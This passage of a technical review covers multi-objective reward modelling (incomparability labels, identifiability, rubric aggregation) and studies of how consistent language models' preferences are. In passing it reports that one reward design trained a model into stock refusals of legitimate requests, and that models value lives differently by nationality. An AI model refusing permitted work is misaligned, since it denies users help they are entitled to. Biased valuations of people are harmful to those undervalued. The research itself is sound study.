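Improving A to A+ still leaves it incomparable with B, so the model captures that part of the small-improvement argument. It does less well at comparing A+ with A, which A+ dominates by a single point. If all the scores were multiplied by ten, A+ would beat A with probability 0.80, but "incomparable" would still have probability 0.19. This is because A+'s leads over A on usefulness and safety differ, and the model treats that difference as conflict even though neither lead is negative.

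Drago and colleagues require four things of any such model, whatever its formula:

- "x is better" must become the most likely label as x's lead grows equally on every objective.
- "y is better" must become the most likely label in the reverse case.
- "Equal" must be the most likely label when the utilities are the same.
- "Incomparable" must become the most likely label as x's leads on some objectives and y's leads on the others grow equally.

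Their own model meets these requirements if α is positive, β is zero or negative, and γ is large enough. Any positive γ is large enough for two objectives, but for three it must exceed about 0.31. Otherwise, an output that wins on two objectives and loses on the third would count as better.

The model only approximates Pareto dominance. For two objectives and large differences, "x is better" is more likely than "incomparable" exactly when x has the higher weighted sum at every weight from ½ − γ/√2 to ½ + γ/√2. With γ = 0.5, the range is about 0.15 to 0.85, so a gain on one objective outweighs a loss on the other if the gain is nearly six times as large. The range covers every weight, as dominance requires, when γ is about 0.71. A higher γ can make "incomparable" the most likely label even when x is better on both objectives.

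To prevent this with three objectives, γ must stay below about 0.61. With four, the upper and lower limits meet at about 0.58, so no value of γ satisfies all the conditions.

### Training can get stuck

The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the difference in reward, so if rewards are linear in known features, every local minimum of the training loss is a global minimum. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their requirements has a loss that is convex in the utility differences for every label.

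The loss for the "incomparable" label is not convex, because it is higher midway between two points than at either of them. In the example, the loss is about 0.20 at both δ = (4, −4) and δ = (−4, 4), since swapping the answers doesn't change it. Halfway between, where the utilities are equal, the loss is about 1.54. A learner that starts on one side may therefore stay there, even if the other side would fit the rest of the data better.

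If training finds the best fit overall, the error in the predicted labels has an upper bound that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. If it finds only a local minimum, the bound has an extra term that is proportional to how often reviewers answer "incomparable" and that more data doesn't remove. With two objectives and a fixed number of features, solving a manageable number of convex problems finds the best fit. Nobody has found an equally efficient method for three objectives. In practice, the result matters most for linear rewards, because the loss of a neural reward model isn't convex in its weights even with ordinary two-way labels.

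### What the labels can recover

Suppose training goes perfectly and the learned model predicts every label with the right probability. With two objectives, Drago and colleagues prove that the learned utilities must then match the true ones, apart from which objective comes first and the scale of the conflict between them, given sufficiently varied comparisons. (They ignore a constant added to an objective, which never affects a comparison.)

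Because of the second exception, a developer could recover two mixtures of usefulness and safety and mistake them for the reviewer's values. The predictions depend on γ multiplied by the spread of the leads, so a sensitive reviewer facing small conflicts can have the same label probabilities as a less sensitive one facing large conflicts. For example, if γ = 0.5, we can replace usefulness and safety with one-third of the earlier functions f and g, which gives (2 × usefulness + safety)/3 and (usefulness + 2 × safety)/3. The total stays the same and the difference between the objectives shrinks to a third. If we then raise γ to 1.5, every label keeps its probability.

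With three or more objectives, the labels don't identify the individual objectives. The model uses only the sum of the leads and their spread, and many sets of leads share both. For example, the label probabilities are the same whether x leads y by 3 points on usefulness and ties on safety and honesty, or leads by 2 points each on safety and honesty and trails by 1 on usefulness. The labels therefore can't distinguish the first case, where x dominates y, from the second, where the values conflict.

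The confusion isn't limited to one pair. We can replace usefulness u, safety s and honesty h with

$$\frac{2s + 2h - u}{3}, \qquad \frac{2u + 2h - s}{3}, \qquad \frac{2u + 2s - h}{3},$$

and every label on every pair keeps its probability. The first of these new objectives falls as usefulness rises. Geometrically, this is a half-turn around the line on which all three utilities are equal, and any other rotation around that line works too. With three objectives and a known γ, the unknown part is one angle and a possible reflection, so a few labels about single dimensions might be enough to settle it.

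We can always recover the sum of the utilities from the labels, because discarding the "equal" and "incomparable" labels leaves an ordinary Bradley–Terry model of that sum. The model therefore contains a complete ranking, in units set by the reviewer's clear preferences. The "equal" and "incomparable" labels add information about conflict between the utilities.

### What still holds for the policies

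A developer may not need the individual objectives if the policies trained on them turn out well. Drago and colleagues prove several guarantees, assuming that the learned model predicts the labels exactly and that the developer hasn't set γ too low.

The policy with the highest total utility is the same under the learned and the true utilities, for any number of objectives. Policies that are best under weights close enough to equal are also undominated on the true objectives.

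With two objectives, any policy that is best for some weighting of the learned objectives is also best for some weighting of the true ones. But the developer may miss some good policies, because even putting all the weight on the first mixture above gives usefulness only two-thirds of the weight. With three objectives and more extreme weights, another policy might beat the chosen one on every objective, although never by more than a quarter of the largest range of any objective. With four or more objectives, only the guarantees for equal and nearly equal weights remain.

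The only experiment simulates an agent on a five-by-five grid, rewarded for reaching a target in one corner, staying near the top row and avoiding obstacles. A simulated expert labelled 5,000 pairs of 20-step trajectories. With the first two objectives, the learned rewards, averaged over ten runs, closely matched the true reward for each cell. With all three, part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the rewards learned for the other objectives, and the "top row" objective gained a reward at the target, as the theory predicts. The expert followed the model exactly and the learner knew the true γ, so the experiment doesn't show whether human reviewers use the four labels as the model assumes.

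### Several rewards from two-way labels

Other researchers keep the usual two labels and make stronger assumptions about how people choose. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, assume that a person applies a hidden weighting to several objectives and then reports a noisy preference. They calculate that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of objectives. But their proof covers only estimating the weights when the differences between two trajectories on each objective are already known. If the objectives are unknown too, comparisons from a person with one fixed weighting give information only about her weighted total, which could be the sum of any number of objectives.

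Priorities are easier to infer from preferences. LORI, a lexicographic method by Hüyük and colleagues, learns an ordered list of rewards and a threshold for ignoring small differences on each. In a simulated cancer-treatment task, the simulated clinicians' first priority was to keep the average white blood cell count above 5, and their second was to shrink the tumour. After 1,000 comparisons, LORI correctly predicted 92.4% of new preferences, against 89.1% for a single-reward model. The test favoured LORI because the simulated preferences followed its own model.

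Hüyük and colleagues also applied LORI to about 2.5 million comparisons implied by American liver allocations in 2019. A single reward traded a patient's need against the expected benefit at a constant rate. Under the rewards LORI learned, almost no difference in benefit could outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days of expected survival without a transplant. The allocation system offers livers according to need, and clinicians may then decline an offer to wait for a better match, so LORI may have recovered the order of the procedure as much as anyone's values.

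### Separate labels for each dimension

The rotation problem disappears if reviewers judge each dimension separately, because each part of the reward model then has its own target. Developers have done this since at least 2023. Safe RLHF collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness and trained a model for each. The HelpSteer datasets contain ratings of answers on several attributes. ArmoRM predicted 19 attributes drawn from different datasets and used a small network to weight them for each prompt, as described in *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

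In a multi-head reward model, one language model processes the answer, and several small output layers, or heads, each turn the model's internal state into a score. Wang and colleagues' system has five heads, for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. They first trained a language model as an ordinary scalar reward model on about 95,000 comparisons and then froze it. Two other language models, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash, scored from 1 to 5 each answer in 10,000 pairs on each dimension, and the heads learned to predict the average of the two models' scores. The final reward is the unweighted average of the five heads' scores.

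The larger version picked the better answer 68.06% of the time, averaged over four benchmarks. On a set of human preferences about educational answers, it reached 64.40%, against 56.50% for the best comparable scalar model. The separate scores also let a developer see why an answer lost. But the training targets came from language models, so the heads learned to predict how those models rate clarity or accuracy.

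Some systems also learn how to combine the dimensions. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains attribute heads alongside a head for overall preference, all using the same embedding. *Pragma-VL* (2026), on models that handle images and text, describes helpfulness and harmlessness heads that feed a final head, which predicts a weighted score. Training with that reward brought only marginal improvements, but training with a single-head reward did much worse, and the model learned to give stock refusals to both harmful and legitimate requests.

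### How closely the scores move together

If the scores from all the heads are strongly correlated, a model with five heads gives little more information than a single score. Figures for the correlation between heads are hard to find. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* assumes that the attribute scores, taken together, correlate positively with overall preference, because better answers tend to be better in several ways. This assumption is reasonable for helpfulness and correctness, but less so for values that conflict.

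Two pieces of indirect evidence suggest that heads can differ. Wang and colleagues report that each head's score correlates most strongly with the teachers' scores for its own dimension, and falls furthest when an answer gets worse on that dimension. *reward-lens* (2026), which introduces tools for inspecting reward models, compares the ten internal components that matter most for each of four dimensions. The overlap between dimensions was 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM and 0.82 to 1.00 in Skywork, a single-score model, where 1 means the same ten components. But two heads could use different components and still rank answers the same way.

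### Adding up rubric scores

A rubric is a list of criteria for one task, such as "mentions that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure". A language model checks each criterion, and the developer combines the results into a reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula. If $s_i$ is 1 when an answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight, which is negative for things to avoid, the reward is

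$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i > 0} w_i},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. An answer can therefore make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. Suppose the warning about blood pressure has a weight of 4, and five points of style have a weight of 1 each. A polished answer without the warning scores 5/9, while a plain answer with it scores 4/9.

Equal weights make this worse. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that several minor criteria can then outweigh an essential one, and that overlapping criteria reward the same property twice. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that equal weights don't give criteria equal influence. They define a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for answers that meet it minus the average for answers that don't. If the judge is confident about one criterion and hesitant about another,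 the gains might be 30 and 10, so the first counts three times as much.

Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gain, but this made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. One reason is that dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion. They got better results by limiting how far any single criterion can separate two answers. However, these limits depend on the other answers in the group, so the order of two answers can change when a third is added.

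Other papers depart further from a simple sum. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an answer gets no reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them, even if it does well on everything else. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph of the dependencies between criteria to adjust the scores before combining them. It could reduce the credit for a clear dosing schedule when the dose is wrong.

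It is unclear how much these choices matter. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and judgments fixed and changed only how the scores were weighted and grouped. It found no consistent improvement and concluded that the design of the criteria matters more. A better formula can't help if the rubric has no criterion for the warning.

### Do these scores satisfy preferential independence?

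The scores in a plain average are preferentially independent, as in any sum. The other rules differ.

| System | How it combines scores | Are the scores preferentially independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Plain average | Yes |
| ArmoRM | Weighted average, with weights that depend on the prompt | Yes, within one prompt |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, standard formula | Weighted sum, cut off at 0 and 1 | Yes, except at the cut-offs |
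| *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* | Weighted sum, or zero if essential criteria fail | No |
| *Pragma-VL*, two-stage design | Learned final head | Only if the head learns an additive rule |

To see why the fourth rule fails, suppose two essential criteria have a weight of 0.4 each and an optional one has a weight of 0.2. Answer A scores 0.7 on the first essential criterion and 1 on the optional one, while answer B scores 1 and 0. If both score 1 on the second essential criterion, A wins by 0.88 to 0.80. If both score 0.7 on it, B wins by 0.68 to 0, because A now has two partly met essential criteria and gets nothing. The developer may want this reversal, since a second weakness in an essential respect can make an answer unusable.

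*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes an idealised judge whose dimensions and weights depend on both the prompt and the pair of answers being compared. If the weights depended only on the prompt, each prompt would still have a consistent ranking, but weights that change from pair to pair can produce a cycle, as they did for the earlier reviewer who ignored small gaps in safety.

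None of this shows whether people's preferences are independent. A plain average treats its scores as independent even if reviewers prefer a confident tone only when the answer is correct. Averaging also doesn't guarantee that the reward responds independently to changes in the text, because each head takes the whole answer as input. A clarity head might reward a neat schedule when the dose is right and penalise it when the dose is wrong.

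Nobody appears to have published a direct test of preferential independence in learned reward models. The closest work, *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026), tested whether language models' numerical judgments about a person's preferences fit any single utility function, and found that they don't. A model could pass that test and still violate preferential independence, because a utility function need not be additive.

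### A test on a grid

A developer could test independence by writing 16 answers to the same prompt, one for each combination of four levels of two attributes. The developer would need to do this for perhaps a hundred prompts. Correctness and confidence would make a good first pair, because there is a specific reason to expect independence to fail for them, and usefulness and safety would make a good second.

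The developer first counts order reversals. For each pair of levels of one attribute and each pair of levels of the other, the developer checks whether the first pair keeps the same order at both levels of the second. This gives 36 checks for each attribute, or 72 per grid. A reversal occurs, for example, if a confident answer beats a hesitant one when both are correct but loses to it when both are wrong.

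Second, the developer should count failures of double cancellation in the three-by-three grids that have no reversals. A four-by-four grid contains 16 three-by-three grids in total. On a three-by-three grid without reversals or ties, a random ranking rules out an additive score one time in seven. A failure rate near one in seven would therefore be no better than chance, and a rate near zero would support adding the scores.

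People should judge the same answers. Comparing every pair in a grid takes 120 judgments, but finding reversals takes only the 48 pairs that share a level of one attribute. If people's preferences reverse and the reward model's don't, the model has missed a real interaction. When only the model's preferences reverse, something else about the text is probably affecting its score. Running the test on each head as well as on the final reward would help locate the problem.

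The developer should test double cancellation on each person's judgments separately, because majority verdicts can violate it even when three people each add up usefulness and safety consistently, if they give the levels different values. Majority voting doesn't introduce reversals. If each person's order on one attribute stays the same at every level of the other, so does the majority's.

Writing the answers is the hardest part. A stronger warning usually makes an answer longer, and reward models may respond to the length rather than the warning. The developer could write several versions of each answer, match their lengths, and have separate reviewers confirm that each edit changed only the intended attribute. A reversal should count only if it appears in most versions.

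## Tests of consistency in language models' own comparisons

Language models now make many comparisons that people used to make. They label preference data, judge which of two answers is better, and choose between actions as agents. Any inconsistency in these comparisons passes into the rankings and reward models that developers build from them.

Consistency alone doesn't make a model's comparisons good. A model could consistently rank outcomes in an order that no person would endorse, or its actions could fail to match the ranking it gives when asked. Most studies test only for consistency, so whether people would endorse the ranking and whether the model acts on it need separate evidence.

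### One noisy ranking or several?

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models had to choose the funnier joke, the person to sacrifice to a runaway car, the American city with more people, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model compared every pair of items repeatedly, with four wordings of the prompt and both orders of the options.

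Researchers usually treat contradictory answers as random noise around a single ranking. If each item had one score and the same kind of noise affected every item, the choices would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. A model that picked x over z 65% of the time when this condition required at least 80% would fall short by 15 percentage points.

Random sampling produces some shortfall even when a single score explains the choices. To estimate how much, Chawla and colleagues calculated each item's average share of wins, fitted a curve that converts the gap between two items' averages into a probability of winning, and simulated 1,000 data sets from that curve. In nearly every combination of model and task, the real choices fell short by significantly more than the simulated ones. This remained true when they fixed the wording and the order of the options. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended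 to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

A mixture of consistent rankings could produce this pattern, just as groups of consistent labellers can produce a majority cycle. Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted the formula

$$P(x \succ y) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x) - r_k(y)\big)\right].$$

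Each answer uses ranking k with probability $\pi_k$. With probability $\alpha_k$, the choice is then a coin toss, and otherwise it follows the Bradley–Terry model with rewards $r_k$. This describes only the pattern of choices, not how the language model computes them.

The fit allowed up to five rankings. The table shows the effective number, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and 2 if two rankings share it equally. An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly.

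| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

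The evidence against a single noisy ranking is stronger than the evidence for several rankings. In eight of the 28 cases, the mixture needed only one ranking, but the choices still violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than chance would explain, so something other than multiple rankings must cause those violations. The estimates close to 5 are also uncertain, because 5 was the maximum and the method was less accurate on simulated data with five rankings.

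Chawla and colleagues also tested how well the mixture predicted choices on pairs that weren't used to fit it. It usually matched or beat a single ranking, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. It gained little or nothing on jokes and city populations, although the fitted mixture contained more than one ranking for most of the models.

Small changes in how a judge weighs different values could also explain some violations. The earlier reviewer violates strong stochastic transitivity because their weight on usefulness changes a little from one choice to the next, without switching between distinct systems of value. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate a mixture of rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

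Even when a mixture of rankings fits well, the rankings may not represent different values. The rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B reflected confusion about a fact. Two of them placed Denver, the 19th largest American city, third, and the one with the most weight placed it 41st. A developer who found several rankings in a model's judgments of medical answers would have to check whether they came from different priorities or different mistakes about the drugs.

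### How one utility can still predict most choices

Other researchers have found that a single utility function fits language models' choices well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus, to choose between outcomes in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. One outcome might save 1,000 people from a named country, and another might save 60 giant pandas. For each model and area, they fitted one utility per outcome and used these to predict choices left out of the fit. The average accuracy was 94.4%, and the lowest of the 28 results was 88.9%.

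The outcomes may have made the choices easier to predict. In three of the four areas, each outcome came with a number of people or animals saved, so many pairs would be easy for a model that favours larger numbers. But these numbers can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy was still 92.1% for policies, which had none.

Both studies used forced choice, so it doesn't explain the difference either. It does limit what they can show, because even if two outcomes are incomparable for a model, it still has to name one, and the studies count that answer as a preference. Chawla and colleagues note that models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases, or say that they are picking at random.

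Accuracy depends on predicting which option a model picks, while strong stochastic transitivity also depends on how often the model picks it. The reviewer in the earlier example always picks A+ over A, picks A+ over B 87% of the time, and splits evenly between A and B. A ranking with A+ first predicts her usual choice in both pairs where she has one, but her choices violate strong stochastic transitivity.

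A statistically significant violation can also be tiny. The typical shortfall beyond chance, averaged over triples of items, was only 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, but about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas. The two studies are therefore compatible, since one ranking can predict most choices even when it doesn't explain their frequencies. Applying both measures to the same choices would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the models and the items.

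### The order is more stable than the strength

In 2024, language models' preferences depended heavily on which option came first. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024), Zhao, Wang and Peng asked five models to compare possible answers to multiple-choice questions. When they swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4o picked the same one in only 67% of pairs, compared with about 50% for random choices. When they asked it to rank four answers from worst to best instead of best to worst, it gave the same ranking only 45% of the time.

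Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, ran a broader set of tests on twelve models, including Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Each model chose between investment portfolios described by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. It had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. A score of 1 is perfect.

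| Test | What a model must do to pass | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| "Completeness" | Answer with one of the letters offered | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Give both letters the same probability when the portfolios are identical | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Prefer a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Rank three portfolios without a cycle | 0.857–1.000 |
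| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one joins them | 0.122–0.920 |

A model for which two portfolios are incomparable would still get a perfect score on the completeness test if it picked a letter arbitrarily, so the test doesn't show whether the model has a preference or a tie for every pair. Before computing the transitivity scores, Buchanan and Foster corrected for position bias by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results. A developer who asks for each comparison only once doesn't get that correction.

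The low scores for independence of irrelevant alternatives reflect changes in how strongly a model prefers one portfolio to another. According to Buchanan and Foster, the order of the portfolios stays relatively stable. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 is equivalent to a fifteenfold change in the odds between the original two portfolios, and the best score, Llama 3.1 8B's 0.920, to a change of about 17%. The models' scores may differ partly because some models' preferences respond more sharply to a difference in utility. Among the seven open-weight models, Gemma 4's respond most sharply and Llama 3.1 8B's least, so the same disturbance in utility would change Gemma 4's odds much more.

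Buchanan and Foster then fitted a utility function to each model's choices:

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2) = (\mu - \beta\mu^2) - \beta\sigma^2,$$

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β is the model's aversion to risk. The function is additive, with one term for return and one for risk. It explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' strength of preference. This suggests that an additive score can describe how these models trade off two clearly stated numbers, although a good fit is not a direct test of double cancellation.

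Reasoning before answering may improve consistency. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models for completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence for lotteries, and found that models satisfied these conditions more often when they reasoned first. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B chose between a sure payment and a gamble almost exactly by expected value. But reasoning doesn't guarantee consistency where there is no such formula to follow. DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning model, needed the most rankings of any model in Chawla and colleagues' moral dilemmas.

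### Two ways to ask for a price

Strength of preference matters even more when developers ask for it directly. Ford and colleagues described a person's tastes to models and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In the first, the model had to state the most the person would pay for an item. In the second, it was given two items with listed prices and had to state how much the second price would need to change to make the person indifferent between them.

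A model's estimates of what someone would pay for each item should agree with its answers when it compares offers directly. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $200 for one room and $260 for another, and the rooms are listed at $150 and $180. The first room is then worth $50 more than its price and the second $80 more, so the second could cost $30 more before the traveller became indifferent between them. If the model gives a different amount when asked directly, no single set of dollar values can reproduce all its answers. The test works for any item values and assumes only that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price.

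Ford and colleagues asked six models (GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS 120B, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.6 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) the same 300 questions, 15 times each. They divided the questions into nine groups, one for each combination of three types of item and three descriptions of a person. For five of the models, no single utility function fitted the answers in any group. For Qwen, the researchers could reject a single utility function in only four groups, but its answers about hotels were further from the best-fitting utility than any other model's, so this result doesn't make it the most consistent model. Qwen's answers probably varied more from one attempt to the next, which would make a lasting inconsistency harder to detect.

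The average error of the best-fitting utility was 2% to 6% of the listed price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. The order of the offers was again more consistent than the sizes of the differences between them. The two kinds of question gave significantly different estimates in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, but the estimates clearly ranked the offers in opposite orders in only 2% to 13%.

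A developer who uses a language model as a judge can therefore rely more on the order of its preferences than on their strength. Errors in strength matter more for reinforcement learning than for best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order. The developer also shouldn't mix the model's dollar estimates or scores with its pairwise choices without checking that the two agree.

### When stated preferences leave a pair undecided

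An assistant acting for a user may know only some of her preferences. If all it knows is that she prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, it can't work out whether she prefers A+ to B. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested whether models recognise such cases. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-OSS 120B lists of preferences and asked questions, some of which the lists didn't settle. They counted a response to an unsettled question as correct only if it said the answer could not be determined.

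The models did much worse on unsettled questions than on otherwise similar questions with a definite answer, and their accuracy fell almost to zero in several settings. Among the unsettled questions, they did best on those where an item was missing from a list. Comparisons were harder because the models were given every item and had to work out that no answer followed.

The clearest error involved bundles of items. Suppose a user has ranked four items. Her ranking doesn't settle whether she would prefer the first and fourth together or the second and third together, because neither bundle is better item by item. All four models still chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item in almost every such case, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20.

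This is lexicographic priority, which nobody had asked the models to use. Their responses only occasionally mentioned assuming such a rule, and counting those that did as correct hardly changed the results. An assistant that booked holidays this way could choose a package for its excellent hotel and ignore everything else in it.

Partial orders produced different mistakes. To tell whether one item ranks above another, a model has to look for a chain of stated preferences that connects them. When no chain existed, Claude and Gemini often gave an answer anyway, sometimes by counting how many other items each one beat, or they rejected the list as faulty. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B stopped searching too early and called pairs undecided when a chain did connect them. These two models scored well on the undecided pairs and badly on the others, so a test with only undecided pairs would have overstated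 their ability.

Adding the words "if known" to the question helped on some tasks, and offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer choice helped most. On partial orders, however, this option helped Gemini detect undecided pairs but led Claude to choose it for pairs that the list did settle. Letting the models write and run code removed the errors caused by long lists, but the models still got every undecided bundle comparison wrong because they built their assumptions into the programs.

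OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, whose error rates may differ. A developer who adds such an option should still test it on both settled and unsettled pairs, because a model can use the option more often without using it better.

"Not enough information" also differs from "incomparable". The user may have a firm preference between A+ and B that she hasn't mentioned, in which case the assistant should ask her. But asking again won't help if she has thought about both and can't rank them. Hosseini and colleagues tested whether models notice that stated preferences don't settle a question, so it remains open whether a model could recognise incomparability in its own judgments.

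### Do the choices match people's values?

Earlier researchers found that models value people of some nationalities above others, which their developers did not intend. In Zhou and Ackerman's data, one utility function predicted choices between countries with 93% accuracy, but this consistency does not make ranking lives by nationality any more acceptable.

Chawla and colleagues could compare models with people on the moral dilemmas because people had already answered them online for the Moral Machine project. The human choices also fitted a mixture of rankings. One, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, over children and pregnant women. A third had the remaining 15%.

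Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, which resembled the most common human one (correlation 0.68) and was unrelated to the least common one. Gemma 3 12B had several rankings, but they matched neither of the two main human ones. So a model can be more consistent than people because it leaves out minority views, and a model with several rankings doesn't necessarily represent the variety of human views.

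For personal decisions, the relevant comparison is between the model's answers and the individual user's. Ford and colleagues point out that even perfectly consistent estimates of what someone would pay could be wrong about that person, and their study collected no human answers to check the estimates against. People also give inconsistent answers about prices, so a fair test would ask the same questions of the people whose tastes the prompts describe.

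A model's default trade-off may also have little to do with the user's preferences. All twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models were averse to risk, but the strength of their aversion varied by a factor of almost four. Someone who asks a model to choose an investment without specifying how much risk she wants will therefore get a trade-off that depends on which model she uses. Buchanan and Foster changed this default in Llama 3.1 8B by training it towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched both. Training can therefore set an exchange rate between return and risk, but someone must first choose the rate.

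### Do stated preferences guide behaviour?

Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese to English. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won a competition. This outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models then judged which entry was better, without seeing the promised outcome.

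The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, indistinguishable from chance. Larger differences in utility didn't change this, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either. But when the prompt stressed the importance of doing well, the entries won 77% of comparisons with ordinary ones. The models could therefore improve their work, and the judges could detect a change. Part of that change may have been length, since the instruction also produced longer texts, which the judges tended to favour.

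Some outcomes did affect the writing. When winning would fund something harmful, entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no promised outcome. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this effect may come from safety training rather than the utilities they measured.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. That is reasonable for a model that writes text on request, but it doesn't carry over easily to an agent that decides between outcomes. An agent that allocates medical aid between two countries makes much the same kind of choice as the one used to measure its preferences, and it could favour one country without putting in more effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and others, in which models' advice about donations followed their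 stated preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, studied how language models choose when several aims compete. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B played three games with a scripted partner. In one they contributed to a shared fund, in another they paid to prevent a shared loss, and in the third they drew on a resource that could run out. The researchers described each model's preferences by the weights it gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, the inequality between them and the environment.

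Choices in a game don't reveal these weights directly, because a small contribution could mean that a model cares little about its partner or that it looked only one round ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the weights together with several kinds of imperfect decision-making, including short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat the last move, and random lapses.

They also estimated the weights from 15 separate choice tasks, most of them established in behavioural economics. These estimates did not consistently predict the models' choices in the games. Estimates from one game did help to predict choices in the others, so the models were somewhat consistent across situations with similar conflicts. A developer who wants to know how an agent will trade off usefulness and safety should therefore measure its choices in tasks where the two conflict and its actions have consequences,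 as they will in actual use.
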